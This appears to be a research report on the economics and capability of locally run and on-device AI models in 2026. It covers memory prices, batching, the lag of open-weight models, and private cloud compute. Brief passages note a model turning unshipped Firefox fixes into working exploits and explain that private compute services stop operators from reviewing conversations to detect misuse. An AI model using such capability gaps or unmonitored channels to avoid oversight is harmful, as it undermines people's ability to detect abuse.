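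The main cause is demand from AI data centres. Each gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory in their chips takes up factory capacity that could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple pulls $4,000 512GB Mac Studio upgrade option* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that the largest cloud companies will spend 47% of their 2026 capital budgets on memory and storage chips.

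Manufacturers passed the higher cost of memory on to buyers. Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699, citing memory supply in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Apple added $300 to the price of a $1,699 MacBook Pro in June without changing the laptop. HP told investors in February that memory made up about 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The cheapest RTX 5090 gaming card more than doubled in price in a year, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months.

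Factories haven't made up for this by shipping much more memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times as high, though part of the increase may come from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

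Memory prices are now rising more slowly, but forecasters don't expect them to fall soon. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports quarterly estimates from TrendForce that add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the leading manufacturers' supply would shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Tom's Hardware reports that new factories won't reach volume production before late 2027. A new machine for running large models is therefore likely to stay expensive for at least the next year, although people who bought enough memory before the shortage are unaffected.

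### Why a data centre gets more from each chip

To produce each token, a home machine reads all the weights the model needs for that token, and it does this for one person. A provider can use the same read for hundreds of people by processing their requests together, which is called batching. Epoch AI modelled how much batching helps by estimating the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6.

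Each request in the main version of the model has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. The rack handles it in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache, which takes a lot of calculation but only one read of the weights. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads the weights once for each token, or 1,000 times in all. Together the chips read 576 TB a second, so each pass through the 500 GB of weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

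Reading the weights therefore takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many requests the rack is handling. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading for its own cache and about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. The rack can calculate for some requests while it reads for others, so a batch of B requests takes whichever is longer, 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of reading or 1.5 × B milliseconds of calculation.

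With 100 requests, reading from memory takes 919 milliseconds and calculation takes only 150, so the chips are mostly waiting for memory. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With about 870 requests, the two times are equal and output reaches about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, the chips are already calculating all the time, so doubling the number of requests would double everyone's wait without raising output.

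Real systems fall short of this. Epoch AI added speculative decoding to its model and adjusted it to match 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. Epoch AI inferred from the runs that chips achieve about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The corrected estimate for the rack was 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip. This is still an extrapolation, because the benchmark runs with the highest output used far fewer than the rack's 72 chips.

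Batching helps less when prompts are longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI considers typical for coding agents, batching on the rack stops helping at about 130 simultaneous requests rather than 870, because each request needs much more calculation. Most home users will never have even 130 requests at once. Someone who runs thirty agents at once, like the engineer with the HP machine, gets part of the benefit.

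### What a token costs at home

The cost per token on a home machine depends mostly on how much of the time the machine is busy. Two examples show the range. The first is the $22,299 Mac Studio running Kimi K2.6. Its bandwidth allows 75 tokens a second, but suppose it averages 50. The second is a $3,999 Surface Laptop Ultra with 48 GB of memory, running the 35-billion-weight model at the 89 tokens a second from the test. Suppose also that both machines last four years and have no resale value, and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The Mac draws 300 watts while working and the laptop draws 100.

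| Share of the time the machine is writing | Mac Studio, Kimi K2.6 | Surface laptop, 35-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (72 minutes a day) | $71 | $7.20 |
| 25% (6 hours a day) | $14.50 | $1.50 |
| 80% (about 19 hours a day) | $4.80 | $0.50 |

*Cost per million output tokens, including purchase and electricity.*

In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 on its API. To match that price, the Mac would have to generate output for about 96% of its life. API customers also pay for prompt tokens, which raises their total cost above $4 per million output tokens, but the Mac also has to spend time processing prompts. At the 2025 price of $9,499, a machine of the same speed would have broken even at about 41%. Heavy users could plausibly have saved money at that price, but the memory shortage made such savings implausible.

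Running Kimi K2.6 on the Mac can save money if it replaces a more expensive model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens in May, and the Mac would be cheaper at a utilisation of about 12%. This applies only to work that Kimi K2.6 does well enough, since it scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The laptop looks better, but its model is much smaller, so $4 is the wrong price to compare it with. If a host charged $1 per million tokens for the same small model, the laptop would need to be busy about 38% of the time to compete. But many people would have bought the laptop anyway, and for them an extra million tokens costs only about six cents in electricity. Someone who already owns a gaming PC also pays only for electricity, so average costs are a poor guide to whether existing owners will run models locally.

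The gap between the Mac and the data centre comes from batching. At full load, one chip in Epoch AI's rack would generate about 20 million tokens an hour, worth $80 at Moonshot's price. The Mac generates 180,000 an hour, worth 72 cents. Providers don't keep every chip fully loaded, but they can combine demand from customers in different time zones, which a household can't do.

Agents that work overnight make fuller use of a private machine. Alex Lisle, the chief technology officer of the security company Reality Defender, told IT Brew that he runs a different model on each of four DGX Sparks. One model writes code, another looks for flaws in it, and they go through eight or nine rounds. He had tried this with hosted models but found that it used millions of tokens and cost too much. The four machines cost about $19,000 in total at the February price, but after that each extra round costs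 only electricity.

The four-year lifetime is the least certain assumption. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Someone who already owns a machine can benefit from better algorithms by downloading newer models, but cheaper hardware and competition help only people who are still buying. However, prices may not keep falling this quickly. Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow the supply of chips, which would raise the price of large hosted models and make a machine bought today a better deal.

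### Pooling machines over the internet

People who can't afford enough memory could split a model across many home computers, but this is slow over ordinary internet connections because each token has to pass through every part of the model in order. If ten computers each hold a tenth of the model and each connection adds 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least half a second. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) ran a 176-billion-weight model this way on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. Sending whole requests to different computers avoids most of the delay, but then each computer must hold an entire model. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *DICOMPUTE*. They promote a distributed network of their own, but warn against assuming that split models will run efficiently over the internet. They also point out that encrypting a request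 in transit doesn't stop the operator of the receiving computer from reading it. Pooling computers can let users avoid the companies that serve models, but they then have to trust strangers with their prompts.

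## How far behind the best models are the ones people can run themselves?

The gap depends mostly on the hardware. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, but running these open-weight models takes a server or a very expensive desktop. The best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card are about a year behind. Both figures come from benchmarks, which probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, especially small ones.

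### The best open-weight model of any size

Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. From January to late May 2026 it averaged four months, slightly more than the three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

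Counting an open-weight model as behind only if it is "significantly" worse shortens the measured lag. Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. Noisier scores make that threshold easier to meet. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher raises the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which used a different method, was 5 to 22 months, and the International AI Safety Report put the lag at about a year in 2025. Lag estimates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method behind them.

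By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was already at least five months behind when Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model came out.

Measuring the lag only up to the open model's release day gives a smaller number. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. DeepSeek V3 had been 9.8 months behind in December 2024. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is for reaching 51, and open developers may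 take longer to reach 60.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points. The gap averaged 8 points from January to May, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The gap seems to open and close in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading developer finding a new method and jumping ahead, after which others work out the method and copy it, partly by training on the leader's output. The team, at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, ran a separate set of benchmarks for each generation of models. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the next generation, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The team concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each generation. That trend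 rests on three data points, and the last one changes by more than a month depending on which closed model it is measured from.

All of these lags probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models and can take months to release others. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks, and they attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around Fable.

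### The lag in cyber ability

Cyber ability has had more scrutiny than any other single skill, and the estimates agree fairly well. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, depending on the type of test. On narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through over many steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. In earlier internal tests, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

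Three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. 4o4-ai, a site that covers the newsletter Import AI, gives a secondhand account of a study that used a different method. The researchers had professional hackers estimate how long each task takes a person, then measured how long a task each model could handle. By that measure, GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

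About half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag in cyber, but every figure behind it rests on a model from Z.ai, so the lag could grow if that company stopped publishing weights. The best closed models also improved a lot just after the ones that GLM-5.2 matched. AISI counts Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it has seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes' findings are compatible, because a model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker if the best models improved a lot in those months.

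### The best model that fits on one card

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 are far too large for a gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the models that do fit lag behind the best models. It assumed 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, which allows about 28 billion weights on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. It drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit on these cards and another through the best scores of any model, and measured how many months apart the lines were.

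| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

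Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The results in the table fit that warning. The longest lag is on LM Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions and developers can't prepare by training a model on exam problems. But LM Arena is also where small models were catching up, gaining 125 rating points a year against 80 for frontier models.

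The short context also matters because reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cache for that many tokens takes about 16 GB rather than 7. This leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion weights, so EXAONE would no longer fit. Models with compressed caches are less affected.

### Card-sized models in 2026

Epoch AI has since scored at least one newer model of about the right size, Qwen 3.5 Flash. It is Alibaba's hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights (about 19 GB at 4 bits), and it scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 142.0 in February 2025 and o3 reached 147.3 that April. The frontier therefore passed 144.9 between those dates, which implies a lag of ten to twelve months on the stricter test. Qwen 3.6 Flash, released two months after Qwen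 3.5 Flash, scored only 145.2. Epoch AI doesn't list its size, but if it also fits on a card, the lag had grown to at least a year.

At that point Qwen 3.6 Flash was 14 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the top closed model in Epoch AI's table, and Kimi K2.6 was 8 points behind. The home version, at 4 bits per weight, may be a little weaker still, because a hosted model may well use more bits.

Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April 2026, has no ECI score. In a ranking in Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, it scores 39 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 33. Another laptop-sized model, apparently Qwen3.6 35B, scores 43. Gemma needs 17 GB of memory, while gpt-oss-120b, released eight months earlier, needs 63 GB. So models that fit on a consumer graphics card are improving quickly, even if their lag behind the best models isn't shrinking.

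A small model can match a larger one's score without being able to do the same work. On the ECI, Qwen 3.5 Flash also edged past Claude Opus 4.1 (144.7), which had been Anthropic's largest model less than seven months earlier, but few programmers would have treated the two as equals. Cloutier and colleagues recall that in this period Anthropic was making Claude the default coding agent without competing for the top of the leaderboards.

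The best current estimate is that models small enough to run on one graphics card are about a year behind the best models on benchmarks, and probably further behind in actual use. That puts them right at the twelve-month cutoff for a capable model. The best open-weight models overall are well within the cutoff.

### Why other estimates run to two years

Informal estimates of the lag can be much longer or much shorter. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, calculated that 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a phone could run an equally good model, but that a laptop can match a frontier model within three to four months.

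The first figure is higher than Epoch AI's mainly because the device is smaller. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32, so developers need more time to fit the same ability onto the phone. The test also matters. Tunguz compared models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a model that solves those may still be worse than GPT-4o at recalling facts or following a long conversation. The figure for laptops is close to the lag for open-weight models of any size, although most laptops can't hold the largest ones.

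People also disagree about what counts as catching up. Under Epoch AI's looser test, a model can count as caught up even if it is probably slightly worse. Someone who wants a local model to replace a closed one in daily work needs more than equal benchmark scores, and will wait longer. If they have an ordinary laptop instead of a gaming card, the wait could plausibly reach two years, even if everyone agrees on the underlying data.

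### How many everyday questions can a local model answer?

A lag in months doesn't measure how often people need the best model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of chip with about a million queries. Half were real prompts people sent to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions with known answers, and about 38,500 were exam questions. All were single-turn, meaning the user asks once and the model answers once. The paper's headline result is that local models can successfully answer 88.7% of these queries.

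In the 88.7% figure, a query counts as answered if any of the 20 models got it right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71.3%, and Qwen3-14B 60%. To reach 88.7%, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask for each query. Counting this way also rewards luck, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If 20 models chose at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

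"Local" is defined broadly here too. It covers any model that uses up to 20 billion weights per token, regardless of how many it has to store, so it includes gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a Mac with 128 GB of memory but not on a gaming graphics card.

The researchers measured success differently for each type of query. For the ChatGPT prompts, a language model judged the local model's answer against one from Qwen3-235B, and a win or tie for the local model counted as success. Qwen3-235B was a leading open-weight model in August 2025, so this tests whether small models keep up with a large open model, not with the best closed ones. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B itself in another. For the reasoning questions, a judge checked each response against a reference answer. For the exam questions, the researchers checked whether the model chose the correct option.

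At least one local model succeeded on about 98% of chat prompts. The results for reasoning are less clear because the success rate is 88.3% in the main results but 63.0% in a breakdown by subject. The lower figure would reduce the combined rate for chat and reasoning to about 81%. Local models failed on 95% of the hardest reasoning problems.

The trend in local models' success rates is more convincing than the level, because each figure in the trend is for a single model. The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of queries, the best of 2024 on 48.7% and the best of 2025 on 71.3%.

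Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measured efficiency, which they define as accuracy divided by power. Running the same model, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max, and another data-centre chip achieved up to 1.8 times. The B200 also finished sooner, so its advantage in accuracy per unit of energy was larger, at 1.6 to 2.3 times. Each chip handled one query at a time in these tests, which understates the difference in practice. When the B200 processed 64 queries together, its accuracy per unit of energy on Qwen3-8B was about 28 times the M4 Max's.

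Local chips could still save energy overall if they handled only the easy queries. The researchers simulated software that sent each query either to a small model on a Mac or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, and that chose correctly 80% of the time. This used 64% less energy than sending every query to Qwen3-235B, mainly because most queries didn't need such a large model.

### Local models as agents

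Single-turn results are weak evidence about agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish a task. Suppose each step has to succeed and the agent never recovers from a mistake. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete 82% of 20-step tasks, while one that gets 95% right will complete only 36%. Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller, but a gap that is barely noticeable in chat can still determine whether a long task succeeds. Agents also build up long contexts, whereas *Intelligence per Watt* excluded prompts of more than 32,000 characters, roughly 8,000 tokens.

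Its appendix does include a small agent test, with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, and 80 from Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line. The researchers ran the same models on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and, in compressed form, on a 128 GB Mac.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed on the Mac | Tasks completed on the server |
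|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | gpt-oss-120b | 28.2% | 30.4% |

Moving a model from the server to the Mac lowered its score by about two percentage points, which is within the margin of error, though the Mac took about eleven times as long. So the models themselves hold local agents back, at least at sizes that fit on a gaming card, rather than compression or slower hardware. Qwen3-30B, the only model in the table that would fit on such a card, failed more than nine tasks in ten even on the server. It is a 2025 model, and its successors are probably better. The test included no closed models, so it can't show how far local models trail them, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it a sanity check.

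Larger open-weight models do much better. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. But AISI's two kinds of cyber test suggest that even large models lag further behind on longer tasks. A model small enough to fit on a graphics card probably lags by more than a year on long agent tasks, but nobody appears to have measured this well.

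### A steady lag behind a moving frontier

If card-sized models stay twelve months behind, the best one at any date will be about as good as the best closed model of a year earlier. Card-sized models will also improve as fast as closed ones did the year before. If progress in closed models speeds up from 10 index points a year to 20, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20 while the lag stays at twelve months. The same facts can therefore support claims that local models are falling further behind or that they are keeping pace.

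Local models have also become much more capable, which neither claim addresses. In October 2023, Mistral 7B, then a leading small model, scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Twenty-one months later, EXAONE scored 74%. Someone worried about a particular harmful task can estimate when local models will manage it by adding the lag to the date a closed model first does. Defenders have the length of that lag to prepare. A model that is behind may still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

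In a talk at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single gaming card, the 32 GB RTX 5090, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He called this conservative, and it is compared with the trend. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, so a twelve-month lag would put that ability on a gaming card by about March 2027.

In a post on X that traeai (2026) reproduced, Yuchen Jin made the bolder prediction that a gaming PC would run a model in the class of Claude Fable 5 at a decent speed by the end of 2027. That is about 18 months after Fable 5's release, so Jin, too, allows for a lag of more than twelve months. But Jin's gaming PC is more powerful than Osman's card. Jin reports that a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 already runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, at about 24 tokens a second. At 4 bits, the weights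 alone take up 142 GB, so most of them must sit in the computer's ordinary memory.

Both forecasts assume that developers will keep publishing the weights of strong small models, as they did in 2025. Between January and July of that year, the best GPQA-Diamond score among models that fit on an RTX 5090 rose from 62% to 74%.

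## How much AI use runs on the models built into phones and laptops?

Phone and computer makers have put small language models on well over a hundred million devices, but the published figures don't show how much people use them. Most of these models are too weak to count as capable. The makers send harder requests to larger models in data centres, and Apple and Google have designed some of these services so that even the operator can't read what users ask.

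### What Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft install

In June 2026, Apple announced five new models, two of which run on its devices. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion weights. Apple trained its previous model of that size to work with 2 bits per weight, according to the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). At that precision, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB, which leaves room for other apps on a phone with 8 GB of memory.

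The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights and runs only on Apple's most powerful devices. It uses a variation on the mixture-of-experts design that picks experts once per prompt, instead of for each token, and changes them only occasionally during the answer. The other experts can therefore stay in the device's flash storage. If the model used 4 billion weights at 2 bits each, or 1 GB, and the storage delivered 2 GB a second, loading those weights once would take half a second. Reloading them for every token would limit the model to two tokens a second.

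Apple's published tests of the larger model cover reading text aloud and taking dictation, tasks for which the model uses only a billion weights at a time. Apple's three server models handle image generation, complex reasoning and tool use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers as handling work too complex for the models on the device, but gives no threshold. Mitchell points out that the company that controls the interface may also decide whether a request runs on the device or on a server.

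Google's built-in model for Android phones is Gemini Nano. The new version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). It draws on two models from that family, E2B and E4B, which use roughly 2 and 4 billion weights. Google also adapted E2B to the chip in its own Pixel phones. A Pixel 10 can use this version offline for trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart home controls, among other things (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). Other features also use Google's larger Gemini models in the cloud. These include Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings in more languages (Yagnik, 2025, *Private AI Compute*).

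Samsung's newest folding phones also run Gemini Nano 4. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, which went on sale in 2024, include Phi Silica, a model with 3.3 billion weights that does jobs such as summarising and rewriting text. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot runs in the cloud.

To qualify as a Copilot+ PC, a computer needs a neural processing unit (NPU) capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second. An NPU is a part of the chip that does neural network arithmetic using little power. PYMNTS's *Edge AI Is Gaining on the Cloud* reports that AMD's newest laptop chips reach 60 trillion. That is enough for about 10,000 tokens a second from a model with 3 billion weights. But the laptop must also read the weights from memory for each token, and at 4 bits per weight and 130 GB a second, it can generate fewer than 90 tokens a second. A faster NPU can save battery power and shorten the wait while the model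 processes a long prompt, but it doesn't let the laptop hold a better model.

### Why device counts are a poor measure of use

Google (2026) said in April 2026 that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, but how much those devices use it could vary widely. The total would be 70 million requests a day if a tenth of them each made five, and 1.4 billion if half of them each made twenty.

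The figure also combines old and new versions of the model. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reports that at the end of August, Google listed only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4: the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's latest foldables. Someone with an older phone may have a built-in model but not the features Google advertises.

Apple's device count is even less informative. TheWrap's *Apple Services Hit All-Time High of Over $31 Billion* reports that more than 2.5 billion Apple devices are active, but this includes watches and older phones that can't run the new models. Owners of suitable iPhones may not have Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, either. In early November it was still in beta with a waiting list, worked in only six languages, excluded children under 13, and hadn't been released everywhere.

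Apple publishes one count of use. Its chief executive, John Ternus, told investors in November 2026 that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, or about one per active device. But Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) notes that this count covers all of Siri, which people have long used to set alarms and send messages. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple did not say how many people use Siri AI, what share of devices run it or how often people use the features that need a server.

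The figure isn't good evidence of growth either. Laurence, in *Personne n'utilise Siri ?*, compares it with the 1.5 billion daily requests Apple reported in 2024, but notes that the older figure covered only voice requests. Laurence also cites Axios's report of about 2.5 billion daily requests for ChatGPT. These totals count a request for a ten-minute timer the same as a request to draft a contract.

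Apple may not yet know how much AI processing its devices will handle. TechRadar's *Apple's new Siri AI isn't going to be unlimited* reports that the company's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, considered it too early to predict the mix of device and cloud processing. But the servers' share is large enough to affect Apple's plans. Apple has set daily limits on requests that use its servers, intends to sell extra capacity to heavy users, and expects the cost of Siri AI to contribute to lower profit margins.

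Since 2025, Apple has also let other companies' apps use its on-device model, even offline. An app might use it to sort notes or suggest a reply, and the device's owner may not think of this as using AI. A survey asking people whether they use a local model would miss much of this activity, while a count of requests might give it a lot of weight.

### Why the first AI devices moved little work out of the cloud

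The market research firm IDC reached an unflattering verdict on these devices in April 2026. Mainelli and Ma (2026), in *Agents at the Edge*, concluded that the first wave of devices with AI hardware "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They gave four reasons:

- Makers of operating systems promised more than they delivered.
- Software companies didn't adopt the NPU.
- Savings compared with the cloud hadn't appeared.
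- AI in the cloud remained far better.

Apple's record supports the first reason. It delayed its planned Siri improvements by more than a year, and in 2025 its software chief, Craig Federighi, admitted that the original design hadn't reached the quality customers expected.

The claim about energy savings is more contested. Qualcomm's *Shifting AI inference from the cloud to your phone* cites a study in which a Samsung phone used up to 95% less energy than cloud servers running the same models. But Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, acknowledges that the study was small and that the servers weren't optimised. The phone's advantage could shrink greatly or disappear against a well-run data centre that processes requests in batches.

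IDC published no measurement of how much inference had moved, so its conclusion is an expert judgement. The conclusion is more credible because IDC sells research to device makers, who would have preferred to hear that their AI hardware was a success. Qualcomm had a similar incentive but conceded in September 2025 that most inference took place in the cloud.

IDC's forecast deserves more caution, because it is good news for the same customers. Mainelli and Ma expect agents to give devices a second chance, because an agent may need someone's files, location and permissions, much of which is already on their phone or computer. They expect devices to monitor what is going on, coordinate the agents and lower the cost of running millions of them, while the cloud handles the heavy reasoning. They answer the objection that cloud AI keeps getting cheaper only by asking whether prices will fall fast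 enough and by citing the advantages of keeping work close to the data.

Even if this forecast is right, it may not move much capable inference away from providers. The program that coordinates an agent can run on a laptop while every request to a model goes to a provider. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Mainelli and Ma offer as a preview but call "niche for now", can work with hosted models in this way. In a division of labour like the one they describe, providers would lose many small requests but keep most of the difficult ones.

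### Do built-in models count as capable?

Most built-in models probably don't match the best closed model of twelve months earlier. The best models that fit on a gaming graphics card are roughly at that cutoff, and they have about ten times as many weights as AFM 3 Core or Phi Silica. Tunguz's estimate of 23 months for a phone to catch up with GPT-4o also suggests a lag of more than twelve months.

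AFM 3 Core Advanced is the most likely exception, but it probably falls short too. It has only 20 billion weights, compared with 31 to 35 billion for the leading models that fit on a gaming card, and it can't choose new experts for each token. Apple's published results don't settle the question, because they compare its models with Apple's own earlier ones. Human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core to the 2025 version on 45.6% of text prompts and preferred the old one on 23.3%, which is clear progress.

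If phones ran several billion requests a day on models like these, they could account for a large share of all AI requests but almost none of the capable AI use outside the major providers. Estimates of local AI use should therefore count requests to built-in models separately.

In absolute terms, the same models are good enough for many things, including summarising messages and perhaps writing a believable scam text. The maker keeps some control over how they are used because it chooses the safeguards and can update them. But Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone who dislikes Google's restrictions on the phone version can install their own copy.

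### Cloud services that hide requests from their operator

When an Apple device can't handle a request itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple designed the service to meet five requirements:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses the request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protections come from the technology and don't rely on Apple's employees following a policy.
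- **No privileged runtime access:** administrators have no way to look inside a running server, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software that Apple has published.

The user's device enforces these rules before it sends anything. A server must present cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, a step called attestation. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers running Apple-approved software can read it.

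In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, which run Apple's most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple controls the software on these machines, which Google owns. To guard against tampering, Apple keeps a permanent record, verifiable with a public key, of every machine in the Google part of the system. It also requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the components that would be most dangerous if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so early users of the preview had weaker guarantees.

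Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips and uses the same basic approach of attestation and encryption. The hardware encrypts and isolates the memory each request uses so the rest of the host machine can't read it (The Hacker News, 2025). At first the service erased everything at the end of each task, but Google now plans to store information between sessions, with the keys held only on users' devices (Help Net Security, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, 2026). Google has also published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software.

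Unlike most AI providers, the operators of these services can't read their customers' requests. They can still withdraw the model, limit how much each customer uses it and run automatic safety filters inside the protected servers. But they can't go back over old conversations or have a person review a suspicious one. They would therefore find it very hard to connect harmless-looking requests to one another, as Anthropic did to uncover the espionage campaign of 2025.

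Requests to these services are best counted separately because they don't fit neatly into either sense of "outside the major providers". No company sees the prompts, as with a model on a laptop, but a company runs the model and can switch it off. These services also matter more for capable use than on-device models do, since Private AI Compute gives access to Google's most capable Gemini models, according to Yagnik.

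For now, the limits makers place on what people can do also limit the risk. Siri AI mostly carries out single requests, and Google's examples are suggestions and summaries, which are of little help to someone planning a cyberattack. But the technique can be used beyond phone features, and Google Cloud aims to make this kind of protected computing broadly available to its customers. If a customer used it to offer a strong general-purpose model or a coding agent, people could use capable, unmonitored AI without buying any hardware.

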